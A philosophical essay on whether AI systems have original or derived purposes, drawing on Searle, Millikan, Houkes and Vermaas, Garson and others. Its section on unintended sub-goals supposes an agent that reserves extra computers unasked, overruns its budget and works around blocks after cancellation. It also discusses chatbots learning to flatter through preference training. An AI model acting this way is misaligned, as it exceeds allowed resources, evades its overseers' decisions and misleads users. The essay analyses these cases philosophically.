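# Original and Derived Purposes in Designed and Trained Systems

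## What it means for a purpose to be original or derived

Many people argue that an AI system is a mere tool with no goals of its own, because it gets all its purposes from the people who build and use it.

The argument depends on a view of how things come to have purposes, and philosophers have defended several. Some trace purposes to the intentions of a maker or user. Others trace them to a history of selection, to learning, or to the work a living thing does to keep itself alive. Philosophers mostly agree about simple tools like hammers, but they disagree about things that nobody designed and things that people built without specifying their inner workings.

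Five examples cover most of this range. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is colder than a set temperature. A heart pumps blood. An image classifier gives a photograph a label, such as "cat". A game-playing system learns chess or Go from reward, a number that records wins and losses. A chatbot replies to text with text, and many chatbots now also run software and carry out long tasks. Engineers designed every part of the thermostat, but nobody designed the heart. The classifier, the game player and the chatbot are neural networks. Their makers set up a process that shaped them, without writing out what they should do in each case.

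### Purpose, function, goal and intentionality

A purpose can be a function, which is what something is for, or a goal, which is what it aims at. The mere-tool argument is easy to accept if one does not distinguish between the two.

A function is what a thing or part is supposed to do, so failing to do it counts as malfunction. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher John Searle (1995) gives the example of safety valves, whose function is to prevent explosions even when they are too badly made to do so. A function is therefore more than an effect. A heart makes a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, but a quiet heart that pumped well would not be defective.

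A goal is an outcome that a whole system directs its behaviour towards, choosing outputs for their effects. A chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate has checkmate as a goal, since losing a queen is not desirable in itself. Something can have a function without having goals, as the heart does. Human beings have many goals, yet Searle holds that humans as such have no function unless someone thinks of them as parts of a larger system, for example one in which they exist to serve God. Philosophers disagree about when a goal also counts as the system's *own*.

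In philosophy, intentionality means being about something or directed at something; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it in one word as "aboutness". A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a map is about a region. The term is awkward because, as the philosopher Colin Allen (2001) points out in *Intentionality*, "intentional" suggests purpose in everyday English. Intending to do something is only one kind of intentionality, alongside believing, fearing and remembering. Purpose and intentionality are still connected, because a goal concerns a state of affairs that does not exist yet, much as a person can want to ride a unicorn although there are no unicorns. Anything that pursues a goal seems to need some inner state that is about the missing outcome, so a dispute over meaning bears on a dispute over purpose.

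### Searle on intrinsic and derived intentionality

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), begins with three sentences about thirst. Someone who has drunk nothing all day and says "I am thirsty" reports a real state, a feeling that involves a desire to drink. Someone who says "my lawn is thirsty" speaks figuratively. The lawn lacks water, and a person who lacked water would be thirsty. The third sentence, that the French words "j'ai grand soif" mean "I am very thirsty", is literally true, but the words get their meaning from French speakers and could have meant something else or nothing.

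Searle calls the speaker's thirst intrinsic intentionality. Many philosophers prefer to call such intentionality "original", meaning that a thing has it without getting it from anyone else's thoughts, intentions or use. The French sentence has derived intentionality, as do maps of California and pictures of Winston Churchill. The lawn has only "as-if" intentionality, which Searle says is not a kind of intentionality at all. He says the same of a thermostat that is said to "perceive" changes in temperature.

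Calling something derived means accepting that it is real but comes from somewhere else, whereas calling it as-if means denying that it exists. A chatbot's sentence about Paris, for example, is plausibly about Paris, if only because its readers speak the language. But someone who denies that the chatbot *wants* to help its user probably means that it has no such want, which is not a claim about where the want came from.

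Searle defends the distinction between real and as-if intentionality with the example of a falling stone. Everything in nature behaves with some regularity, so an observer could describe the stone as wanting to reach the centre of the earth and following the rule S = ½gt² to get there. If there is no principled difference between this description and a true report of desire, he argues, then everything in the universe has a mind. Daniel Dennett, among others, criticizes the separate distinction between original and derived intentionality, arguing that human intentionality is derived too.

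Searle had applied these ideas to computers well before he set out the three sentences. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding them. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either, and that any intentionality it appears to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

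Some critics answered that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules, work outdoors, and still understand no Chinese. He gave a similar answer to the proposal that a program might simulate the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could carry out the same simulation by opening and closing valves in water pipes, he argued, and still understand no Chinese. If that answer is right, it also applies to today's neural networks, which run as programs on ordinary hardware.

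Searle reached the conclusion of the mere-tool argument from a different premise. He did say that "our tools are extensions of our purposes", but his case does not depend on who made the machine. He accepted that a man-made machine could think, on the ground that "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He denied that running a program is enough. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines more capable than people, he wrote that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", as quoted by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) called the review persuasive and identified the role of consciousness as its main point. Someone who wants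 to reach the same conclusion from the fact that people supply the purposes will need an argument other than Searle's.

The word "derived" also has more than one sense. In *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, Horst (1996) distinguishes two objections to computer models of the mind that use the word. In the first, the dependence is causal, because symbols get their meaning from earlier thoughts that already had meaning. In the second, it is conceptual, because nobody can explain what it is for a symbol to mean something without mentioning the minds that give it meaning. The same distinction applies to purposes. People's actions might cause a thing to have a purpose, which it then keeps whatever they think later. Or the purpose might consist in people's attitudes and disappear when the attitudes do. People who train a network certainly cause it to behave as it does, but the claim that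 its purposes consist in what people think of it is stronger. People who make the mere-tool argument tend to take that stronger claim for granted.

### From meaning to purpose

Searle applied the distinction to functions. A screwdriver has its mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it to be one, use it as one or regard it as one. The meaning of marks on paper is a special case of this, in which people give the marks the function of standing for something else.

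Searle treated the heart in the same way. It is a fact of nature that the heart pumps blood and that this helps the organism survive. But calling pumping the heart's *function*, he argues, adds a value that people hold, that survival is good. If people thought the most important thing was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. Philosophers who ground functions in natural selection reject this view.

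If Searle is right that every function is derived, a heart's as well as a chatbot's, then having a derived function can't be what makes something a mere tool. On his account, police officers and professors also have functions, because they belong to systems that people have built around certain purposes, and they have goals. Even if a chatbot's functions come from people, it may or may not have goals.

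### Three questions in the mere-tool argument

The argument runs together three questions that need separate answers:

- Does the system have a purpose?
- Where did the purpose come from?
- Does the system itself pursue it?

The purpose of a heart is to pump blood. Most accounts trace this purpose to natural selection, while Searle traces it to people who value survival. On either account, the heart does not pursue that purpose. Heart muscle contracts when an electrical signal reaches it, and nothing in the heart chooses the contraction as a way to move blood.

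A thermostat also has a purpose, which is to keep a room near a set temperature, and this one comes from the engineers who designed the device and the person who turns the dial. Whether the thermostat pursues that purpose is less clear. The heating comes on when an open window cools the room and goes off when the room is warm again. This behaviour tracks an outcome as circumstances change, unlike a falling stone's. But the switch closes whenever the sensor reads below the threshold, even if someone has disconnected the boiler. The thermostat therefore has no goal if having one requires choosing outputs for what they bring about, though it would have one under some looser definitions.

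So the thermostat, which gets its purpose entirely from people, comes closer to pursuing a purpose than the heart, which no person designed and which pursues nothing. We cannot tell whether a system pursues a purpose just from knowing where the purpose came from. The mere-tool argument moves from a claim about origin to a claim about pursuit, so it needs the further premise that a system never pursues, as its own, a purpose that others gave it. That premise might be true of neural networks, but it needs a defence.

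### How training shapes a neural network

Whether people give a network its purposes depends partly on what they do when they train it. A neural network is a very long calculation. It turns an input into numbers, combines them over many layers with other numbers called weights, and produces an output. Large chatbots have many billions of weights. These start out random and training adjusts them, so nobody sets them by hand.

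To train an image classifier, engineers collect photographs with correct labels. The network gives each possible label a probability, and a formula called the loss turns these probabilities into a score, where lower is better. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct label. For a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 1.61 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2, and about 0.11 if it gives 0.9.

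Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For every weight, the training program calculates how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

The program repeats this over many examples. Nobody specifies which features of a cat the network should use. When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights, and from then on the classifier receives photographs but no scores.

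Developers first pre-train a chatbot's network on text. The network reads a passage and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next, and the loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the one that comes next in the text. The text already exists, so the network's predictions don't affect what comes next. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of text, including rude or false text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on narrower material. Often they ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a second network to predict which reply people will prefer, and adjust the chatbot's weights so that the second network gives its replies higher scores.

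This last step generally uses reinforcement learning, which is also how the game-playing system learns. The system produces outputs and receives a reward rather than a correct answer, and training makes the outputs that led to higher reward more likely. In chess the reward may arrive only at the end of the game, so an early move can become more likely because of what came after it, even if it lost a piece. By contrast, the score for a classifier's label doesn't depend on what happens next. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots on long tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

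Engineers choose the data, the design of the network and the rule for scoring it, but not the individual weights. They often cannot tell from the weights alone what the network has learned to do.

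## Purposes given by makers and users

An engineer who trains an image classifier does not choose its weights, but she knows what she wants it for. Many philosophers think this is enough to give the classifier a function. On their view, an artifact (a thing people make for some end) has an intention-based function, which is to produce whatever effect someone designed, deployed or uses it to produce. These accounts suit the mere-tool argument best because they trace a thing's purposes directly to people.

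### How an intention sets a standard

In the simplest version, one person's decision is enough to give an artifact a function. The philosopher Karen Neander, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* summarises, held that an artifact gets its function as soon as a designer selects it for an effect she believes or hopes it will have. A bird's wing, by contrast, got its function from a long history of natural selection. Suppose a woman pounds in a nail with the heel of her shoe because she believes it can deliver a hard blow. From then on, hammering is a function of the heel, even if nobody has ever hammered with a shoe before.

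Once someone has chosen a thing to produce an effect, it fails if it doesn't produce it. De Ridder (2006) points out in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* that a worn-out light bulb still has the function of giving light. A broken television is likewise still a television, at least until someone smashes it to pieces. Nobody has a similar right to expect anything of a stone. A classifier that labels a cat "dog" fails in the same way as the bulb. It calculated the label correctly from its weights, and on this account the label is a mistake only because people wanted a different one.

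Examining an object does not reveal this standard. The philosophers of technology Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers say that technical artifacts have a dual nature, since they are physical objects and also things with functions. Kroes's example, which de Ridder discusses, is the Newcomen steam engine, whose main function was to drive water pumps. The behaviour of steam and air pressure, the layout of the boiler, valve and piston, and the movements of these parts explain how the engine can drive a pump, but they do not show that it is *for* driving pumps. De Ridder adds that someone could also use the engine to tear things apart, or an electric guitar to smash loudspeakers, though neither is for that. By the same reasoning, someone who fully understood a network's weights would know what the network can do, but would still not know from this what people want it for.

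People can also know what a thing is for without knowing how it works. Most of us know what televisions are for but not how they work, and the same is often true of developers and the chatbots they build.

Intending a thing to have a function is not always enough to give it one. De Ridder argues that a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks does not end up with a spacecraft, because matchsticks could never make one. To justify saying that a thing has a function, we need evidence that normal examples of it can perform that function.

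### Use plans

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, build this demand for evidence into their theory. It centres on the use plan, a series of considered actions in which someone manipulates objects to reach a goal. A person who wants fresh coffee puts water in the pot, fills the filter with grounds, and so on. A function is a capacity that a plan of this kind relies on. Houkes and Vermaas give four conditions for justifiably ascribing a function to an object. For someone who says that a percolator is for brewing coffee, they are roughly these:

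- She believes that the percolator can brew coffee.
- She believes that the plan leads to fresh coffee partly because the percolator can do this.
- She can justify both beliefs from some body of knowledge.
- She has passed the plan and these beliefs on to other people, or other people have passed the plan on to her and assured her that its designer holds the beliefs.

They call this the ICE theory, for intention, causal role and evolution, where "evolution" means the passing of plans from designers to users and then from user to user. The history of the plan separates an object's function from the other things it does. Cars carry people, pollute and make noise, but their designers selected them for a plan in which they carry people.

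A chatbot can easily meet these conditions. A company may offer one for answering factual questions, tell customers to type a question and read the reply, and have test results suggesting that the replies are usually right. A customer who has read the instructions can justifiably say what the chatbot is for, even if she has never heard of a neural network.

Accounts like this one support the strong claim that a tool's function consists in people's attitudes, as the mere-tool argument assumes. *Why functions are not special dispositions* explains that, on what it calls the planning account, a screwdriver's design function is not a property in the screwdriver. Somebody's plan makes it true that the screwdriver is for driving screws.

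But the four conditions concern only people's beliefs, plans and testimony, and something the object can do. A percolator and a chess-playing network can both meet them, so meeting them does not show whether a thing has goals.

### When makers and users disagree

People often use a thing for a purpose its designer did not have in mind. *Do ecosystems have functions?* uses a stapler to show how intention-based accounts can handle this. The designer's intention normally sets the standard, so a stapler that does not staple is malfunctioning even if it would make a good paperweight. But its owner can adopt a new plan for it and so, in a sense, redesign it as a paperweight. If someone later crushes it to pieces, it fails as a paperweight too.

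In other cases two plans exist side by side. People take a high dose of aspirin occasionally for pain, and a low dose every day to prevent blood clots. Houkes and Vermaas consider the view that the same tablet is a painkiller under one plan and a blood thinner under the other. They limit this relativity by privileging some plans. Proper use follows a plan that has become a social institution, usually because recognised designers drew it up and communicated it. So a screwdriver is not a paint-can opener, even though people open paint cans with screwdrivers. Proper use can be ineffective, because designers make mistakes, and Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction by this gap between proper and effective use.

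The privileged plan is hard to identify when a device has many uses. Houkes and Vermaas say that mobile phones and organisers have a role in many definite plans or in none clearly, and this is even truer of a chatbot. Suppose a developer trains one as a general assistant, a bank deploys it to answer questions about accounts, and a customer asks it for a poem. If it declines, it serves the bank's purpose but not the customer's. We can count the bank's plan as proper use, but that judgment relies on facts about banks and customers. A defender of the mere-tool argument can accept all this, because the competing purposes still come from people.

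Beth Preston, a philosopher who studies material culture, objects to starting from intentions because, she argues, designers' intentions depend on the culture around them. People in cultures that use plates grow up to want plates and to make more of them, so the intention to make plates is reproduced along with the plates. Nobody could intend to put a plate under a potted plant without already having both plates and potted plants. Preston concludes that it makes little sense to ask whether the purpose or the function came first. On her account, a plate's proper function comes from a history in which people reproduced plates for what they did well, and its other uses come from its role in some larger system. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* mentions a related and widespread criticism, that designers' intentions alone cannot explain how artifacts acquire new functions.

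Designers' intentions can set standards even if, as Preston persuasively argues, designers get their ideas from their culture. Someone who learned from her culture to want plates can still complain that the one she made leaks. Preston's account also has trouble with new things that do not work. A failed prototype has no successful ancestors and performs no useful role, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts like hers must either deny it a function or bring in intentions. Fertility talismans are an even harder case, because people have copied them for generations and they have never worked. A trained classifier that labels every animal "dog" is much like a failed prototype. Its makers will say that it does not do what it is supposed to do, and the most obvious reason they are right is that they intended it to do something else.

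### Parts that nobody designed

In most machines the parts have functions too, and intentions can explain those as well as they explain the functions of whole objects, because a designer put each part there to do something. Engineers look at a part's physical structure to say what it is for, and don't usually mention use plans. *The physical connection* (2006) tests whether the ICE theory can reproduce this practice for components, and finds that it can.

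Training produced the parts of a neural network, and no engineer gave them jobs. Neurons (units that each compute one number) and attention heads (units that carry information between positions in a text) are the obvious parts to assign functions to, but they often match no clear role, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). The function of the whole system does not determine what its parts do either. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) classes AI systems by the technical job people design them for, such as predicting the credit risk of individuals. He argues that a system can remain the same system after retraining changes its inner make-up, as long as it does the same job and stays trustworthy to a compatible degree.

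Hurshman (2024) argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* that the components of opaque neural networks have no intention-based functions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. This fits the first of Houkes and Vermaas's conditions, which requires a belief about what the object can do. An engineer may have many beliefs about a chatbot but none about a particular neuron in it.

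If Hurshman is right, the mere-tool argument applies less widely, because the components either have no functions or get them from some other source, most likely training.

#### Deployment functions and Roman concrete

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, offers a reply from metasemantics, the study of what makes something mean what it means. It proposes, in two steps, that people's intentions determine what a state inside a network represents. Many philosophers hold instead that the state represents whatever training selected it to carry information about.

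An AI system as a whole has a *deployment function* to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted of predicting the next word.

In the second step, a component has the deployment function F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, even if nobody has any beliefs about the component. The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but on this view the minerals still had the function of forming them, because doing so helped the concrete withstand the sea, as the Romans wanted.

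The abstract sets three requirements for an account of function that is meant to explain what a network's internal states represent:

- **Normativity.** There must be something the component is supposed to do, so that it can malfunction. A bare causal role in a system does not supply this, because a part that stops playing one role just plays another. Deployment functions do supply it, the argument goes, because people already have a standard for the whole system.
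- **Misrepresentation.** A component must be able to get things wrong. One whose function is to carry information about some fact, and which fails to do so, misrepresents that fact.
- **Explanatory relevance.** The functions must help with what researchers want to explain. Those who study the insides of networks want to predict failures and build models that serve people better, so they mostly care how components contribute to the tasks people use a model for now.

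Functions that come from selection meet the first two requirements as well, so the case for preferring deployment functions rests on the third.

#### Does the concrete example answer Hurshman?

The example does weaken the premise that a part can have an intention-based function only if someone has beliefs about that part. Makers often lack such beliefs. The philosopher Steven Vogel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that building anything requires "black boxes all the way down", because every builder relies on processes that she neither designed nor understands. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was alive, and it would be odd to say that raising the dough became the yeast's function only when biologists found out. The comparison with training is also fairly close, since Roman builders chose a mixture and relied on its chemistry, much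 as engineers choose data and a network design and rely on gradient descent.

But Hurshman could accept every fact about the concrete, including that the minerals formed plates, that the plates made it last, and that the Romans wanted it to last, and still deny that the minerals were *supposed* to form plates.

The best reason for adding it would be that the minerals could malfunction, but the definition, read literally, rules this out. Under the definition, a component has the function F if it contributes by doing F. Minerals that form no plates contribute nothing by forming plates, so they have no such function to fail at. The abstract's phrase "characteristic contribution" suggests that the definition may be repaired by saying that a component has the function F if it *usually* contributes by doing F.

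The repair works reasonably well for a network, whose components run repeatedly. A component might usually help a chatbot by registering which country a question is about. If it registers the country Georgia when someone asks about the American state, it has misrepresented the question. But a component that never did anything useful would have no function to fail at, unlike a heart with a defect from birth, which malfunctions from the start.

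Networks are also harder than concrete to divide into parts. A chemist can identify a mineral without knowing what it does for the concrete. With a network, researchers may have to find out what contributes to the output before they can tell where one component ends and another begins. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a component's role by what activates it, what happens afterwards, or preferably both. One common method collects the inputs that activate a component most strongly, but this shows only a correlation. A component might respond to the names of countries without affecting the network's answers. On the deployment account, it would then have no function of that kind.

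I would therefore not treat the concrete as a complete answer.

The example shows that a part can have a function that comes from people's intentions even if those people do not know about the part. Only experiments on a given network can show which of its parts have such a function.

The third requirement is also open to doubt. Researchers who want to predict failures need to know when a component does something other than what users want. Suppose training shaped a component to detect grass, because most of the cows in the training photographs stood on grass. The component helps label cows correctly when they are on grass, but not when they are on a beach. To foresee that failure, a researcher needs to know what training shaped the component to do, as well as how it contributes to the current task.

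### Sub-goals that nobody intended

A system may also do things its makers never planned, because those things help it do what they did plan. AI safety researchers call intermediate aims that are useful for many different ends *instrumental goals*. Their usual examples are acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains these goals using Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artifacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because makers and users impose that end on it. If the bed burns, it does so because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie holds that AI systems, however complicated inside, are like the bed because people impose ends on them through design, training and deployment.

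An imposed end can still require things that nobody thought of. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, meaning what must be the case if an end is to come about. A house needs materials that can bear its weight. A bed must be stable and roughly level to be good for sleeping on, although wood has no natural purpose connected with sleep. Fourie applies the idea to a system whose training rewards long-range planning and whose users deploy it where resources are scarce. Acquiring resources can then become necessary for the end people gave the system, even if no designer specified it as a goal. He says that this is not a malfunction, and that people should manage such tendencies, for example by reducing how far ahead a system plans, because they cannot remove them like software bugs.

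"Necessary" is often too strong here. An agent with little computing time may do better with more, but it could also work more slowly or stop and ask. Fourie's argument also assumes that all of an artifact's ends come from outside it, and the anthropologist Dan Sperber's work on domesticated plants gives some reason to question that. Sperber counts seedless grapes as artifacts but argues that they keep a biological function, because they attract people who then propagate the vine. Fourie could answer that the vine has this function because it is alive, just as the bed burns because it is wood, and that the silicon a neural network runs on is not alive.

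A sub-goal that nobody intended may still be a derived purpose. Suppose a company deploys an agent to run a long research project, and the agent starts reserving extra computers without being asked, because the project will need them. If functions pass from the concrete to its minerals, they should also pass from the project to the reservations, which serve an end that the company does have.

The answer depends on what else the company wanted. If it wanted the project finished within a budget, and the reservations exceed that budget, then the reservations serve one of the company's ends and defeat another. Fourie expects conflicts like this, because developers, deployers and users impose different ends on the same system. An agent that overspends is working as it should if its purpose is described narrowly, but it is failing if the description includes the budget.

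Whether the agent pursues the extra computers is a separate question, which Fourie's account does not settle because he says that talk of AI systems "pursuing" objectives should be taken as a description of how they function. If the company cancelled the project, the reservations would lose the function they got from the company's plans. The agent might still keep making them, and might find new ways when someone blocked the old ones. The company's intentions could explain how that behaviour began, but it would no longer depend on them.

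Some unplanned behaviour serves no purpose. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who repays him a debt. The meeting looks arranged, but neither went there to meet the other. Fourie thinks that some apparent instrumental goals arise this way, when training, a user's request and the surrounding software combine unexpectedly. Such behaviour has only what Searle would call as-if purpose, not a purpose derived from its makers or users.

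It is harder to tell whether flattery has a purpose. Suppose people comparing a chatbot's replies tend to prefer the flattering ones, and training on those preferences makes flattery more common. The developers used the preferences to judge which replies were helpful, and they did not want flattery. On Fourie's account, flattery may still serve an imposed end, because the developers set up the scoring that rewards it. On an intention-based account, it has no function unless somebody wants the chatbot to flatter. If flattery has a purpose here, that purpose must come from what training rewarded, regardless of what the developers intended.

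## Functions that come from selection

Biologists often say that a heart is for pumping blood and that a zebra's stripes are for keeping off biting flies, without supposing that anyone designed either. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, points out that a biologist who says what the stripes are for usually means to explain why zebras have them. This is puzzling because keeping off flies is an effect of the stripes, and an effect comes after its cause, so it can't produce it.

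### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a function simply is an effect that explains why a thing is there. On his formula, the function of X is Z if and only if:

- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Wright meant his account of functions to cover artifacts as well as organs. A kettle is in the kitchen because it boils water. A designer's intention is one way for an effect to explain a thing's presence, but the account allows others.

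Wright's account counts too many things as functions, as the philosopher Christopher Boorse argued in *Wright on functions* (1976). In his example, a scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. He notices a break in the hose, but before he can mend it he breathes in the gas and passes out. The break releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise he would have mended it. It therefore meets both of Wright's conditions, yet nobody would say that releasing gas is the break's function.

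The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a similar case. A man grips a pole, and an electric current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip continues because it lets the current through. Wright conceded in 2010 that his formula makes letting the current through the function of the grip, and he added that the effect must be some kind of benefit. The formula also has trouble with malfunction. A diseased heart that cannot pump does not have pumping as a consequence, so it seems to fail the formula's first condition.

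Most later writers kept Wright's idea that an effect can explain a thing's presence, but they narrowed the kind of explanation. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, observed that much of the work since 1973 amounts to refining Wright's idea, though several of its contributors deny this.

### Selected effects

The usual refinement is to require a history of selection. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defends the view that a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of it did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for it. Philosophers call this a selected-effects function. This account removes the puzzle about causes, because the effects that explain today's stripes are those of earlier stripes. It also gives the break in the hose no function, because the break did not descend from earlier breaks that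 were selected for leaking.

Suppose that a new variant of the heart appears in a population of animals and pumps better than the usual kind. Animals with the variant leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 that their rivals leave, and the offspring inherit it. At the start 1% of the animals have the variant, which is one for every 99 without it. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.1:

ratio after *n* generations = (1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

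The variant passes 50% of the population when the ratio of variants to non-variants passes 1, so 1.1ⁿ has to exceed 99. After 48 generations 1.1ⁿ is about 97, and after 49 it is about 107, so the variant's share is then nearly 52%. After 100 generations its share is over 99%.

The new heart also makes a thumping sound. Every animal with the new heart has both the sound and the better pumping, so counting animals cannot show which one caused the spread. But a silent heart that pumped equally well would have spread just as quickly, while a heart that made the same sound but pumped no better than its rivals would have stayed near 1%, apart from chance. Only pumping explains the spread, so only pumping is the heart's function.

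The selected-effects view contradicts Searle's claim that hearts would be for thumping if people valued the thumping most. On this view, those people would be wrong about what hearts are for. Searle could accept the whole causal history and still say that the word "malfunction" expresses a preference for survival. Defenders of the view reply that they mean only that a thing cannot do what selection favoured its ancestors for doing, which does not imply that it *ought* to do it in any further sense.

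The appeal to history helps most in explaining malfunction. A heart's history determines its function, even when its present condition prevents it from performing that function. A heart with a defect from birth therefore has the function of pumping even if it never pumps, because the hearts it descends from did. The deployment functions described above are hard to apply to this case because they depend on what a part contributes now.

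The selection that gives a trait its function has to be fairly recent. Penguins' ancestors had forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not malfunctioning wings. Several philosophers therefore define a trait's function by the effects that have recently kept it in the population.

People can help cause a function without the function consisting in what they think. If shepherds breed from the dogs that herd best, the herding instinct of later dogs has a selected-effects function, and it would keep that function even if every shepherd forgot why the breeding began. Garson makes the general point about selection that involves minds, such as an animal's choice of mate. Showing that people helped cause a function is therefore not enough to support the mere-tool argument.

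### Millikan's proper functions

Neander's definition applies only to organisms. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a broader one, on which a thing can have a "proper function" in either of two ways. In the first, an item has the function F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. The copying need not involve genes, so words, customs and manufactured goods can qualify. For example, people still greet each other with "hello" because earlier uses of the word worked as greetings.

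Millikan defends the view that purposes come from history by examining how other accounts would handle failure. Present resemblance doesn't settle what a thing is for, since a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and a can opener that opens no cans is still a can opener. Present dispositions don't settle it either, because they vary with conditions. A mouse tends to run from cats, but not under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, so someone who defines its purposes by its dispositions must say which conditions are normal. Normal conditions can't just be average ones. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, but the remaining mouse's purposes would not have changed. Millikan concludes that the normal conditions for a mouse are roughly those in which such dispositions helped earlier mice survive.

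An obvious objection to the view that functions come from selection is that William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century, before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan answers that she is saying what functions turn out to be, as chemists did when they found that water is H₂O, rather than describing what people have in mind when they talk about functions. Neander, unlike Millikan, thinks that analysing the concept has an important role, but she analyses what modern biologists mean by "function", so Harvey is not a counterexample to her account.

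### "Derived" proper functions

Millikan's second way of having a function covers new items, which are not copies of earlier ones. If a mechanism's function is to bring about some result, and it normally does so by making things suited to the circumstances, then those things acquire that function too. Millikan calls this a *derived* proper function.

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains this with the dance that a honeybee performs after finding nectar. The mechanism that produces dances has three functions, each of which it performs by way of the one before:

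1. It produces a dance that corresponds to the place where the nectar is.
2. It makes other bees fly to that place.
3. It brings in nectar.

If the nectar is to the southeast, the bee's dance gets the functions of sending other bees southeast and bringing in nectar, even if no earlier dance ever sent bees to that spot. The dance inherits only functions that come later in the same chain, so it does not acquire all of its producer's other functions.

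Searle and Millikan use "derived" differently. For Searle, a derived purpose comes from another being's thoughts, intentions or use, while for Millikan, a derived function comes from the function of whatever made the item. A bee's dance has a derived function in Millikan's sense but not in Searle's, because nobody conferred it. The function of a can opener that works on an entirely new principle is derived in both senses. The can opener has no ancestors, so on Millikan's theory its function has to come from the inventor's intention, which itself has a function because of how human minds evolved.

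### Persistence without copying

Garson thinks that selection can create new functions more directly. Some connections in the brain outlast others because of what they do, even though neurons do not have offspring. For example, an infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father faster than a soft one, so the habit of crying piercingly survives and the other habit fades. On Garson's generalized selected-effects theory, an activity is a function of a trait if it caused the trait to reproduce or persist better than its rivals in a population. The cry's past effects explain why the infant still has the habit, and the habit can fail to produce the effect that made it persist. Garson argues that also requiring the trait to reproduce is arbitrary, since these two features were the reasons for accepting selected-effects functions.

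Critics of the view that functions come from selection offered rocks on a beach as a counterexample. The soft rocks wear away and the hard ones remain, so hardness persists because it resists erosion. But resisting erosion is not the function of a rock's hardness, since a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned.

In 2017 and 2019, Garson replied that selection takes place within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. Rocks scattered on a beach do not affect how fast their neighbours erode. Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile do, because the waves rub the harder ones against the softer ones. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, not just its neighbours. Critics offered cases in which rocks would meet this requirement too. Peter Schulte imagined a rockfall in which the rocks smash into one another all the way down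 a mountain, and Brandon Conley suggested rocks in a rock tumbler.

Garson's 2024 revision specifies how the members of a population must affect one another. They must be of the same type and, by using a common resource, change one another's ability to use it. Animals at a pool can do this by drinking the water, which leaves less for the rest, or by helping to drive off another species, which leaves more. The rocks in a tumbler grind each other down, but not by using a common resource. Garson's other reason for the requirement is that functions should be independent of anyone's interests. A researcher can draw the boundary of "the wolves of Idaho" wherever it suits her, so if populations were only groups within such boundaries, a trait's function would depend partly on her choice.

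The revision has an odd result for the heart example. The calculation uses only the two rates of reproduction, so the better heart would pass 50% after the same 49 generations even if its owners had no effect on their rivals. The biologist Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other, and he counted this as natural selection. On Garson's definition, the faster strain would not gain any functions from its success. It is hard to see why a heart should be for pumping only if food is scarce enough for animals to compete over it. Animals of one species nearly always share some resource, so the point seldom matters in biology. It may matter for neural networks, although philosophers also dispute whether gradient descent is selection at all.

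Going back to copying would still leave some awkward cases. Mark Bedau, a critic of selected-effects theories, argued that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection. Crystals do split and grow, but one that fails to split is not defective. Garson hopes his definition will exclude such cases, but it may not, because crystals growing in the same solution draw on a common supply of minerals.

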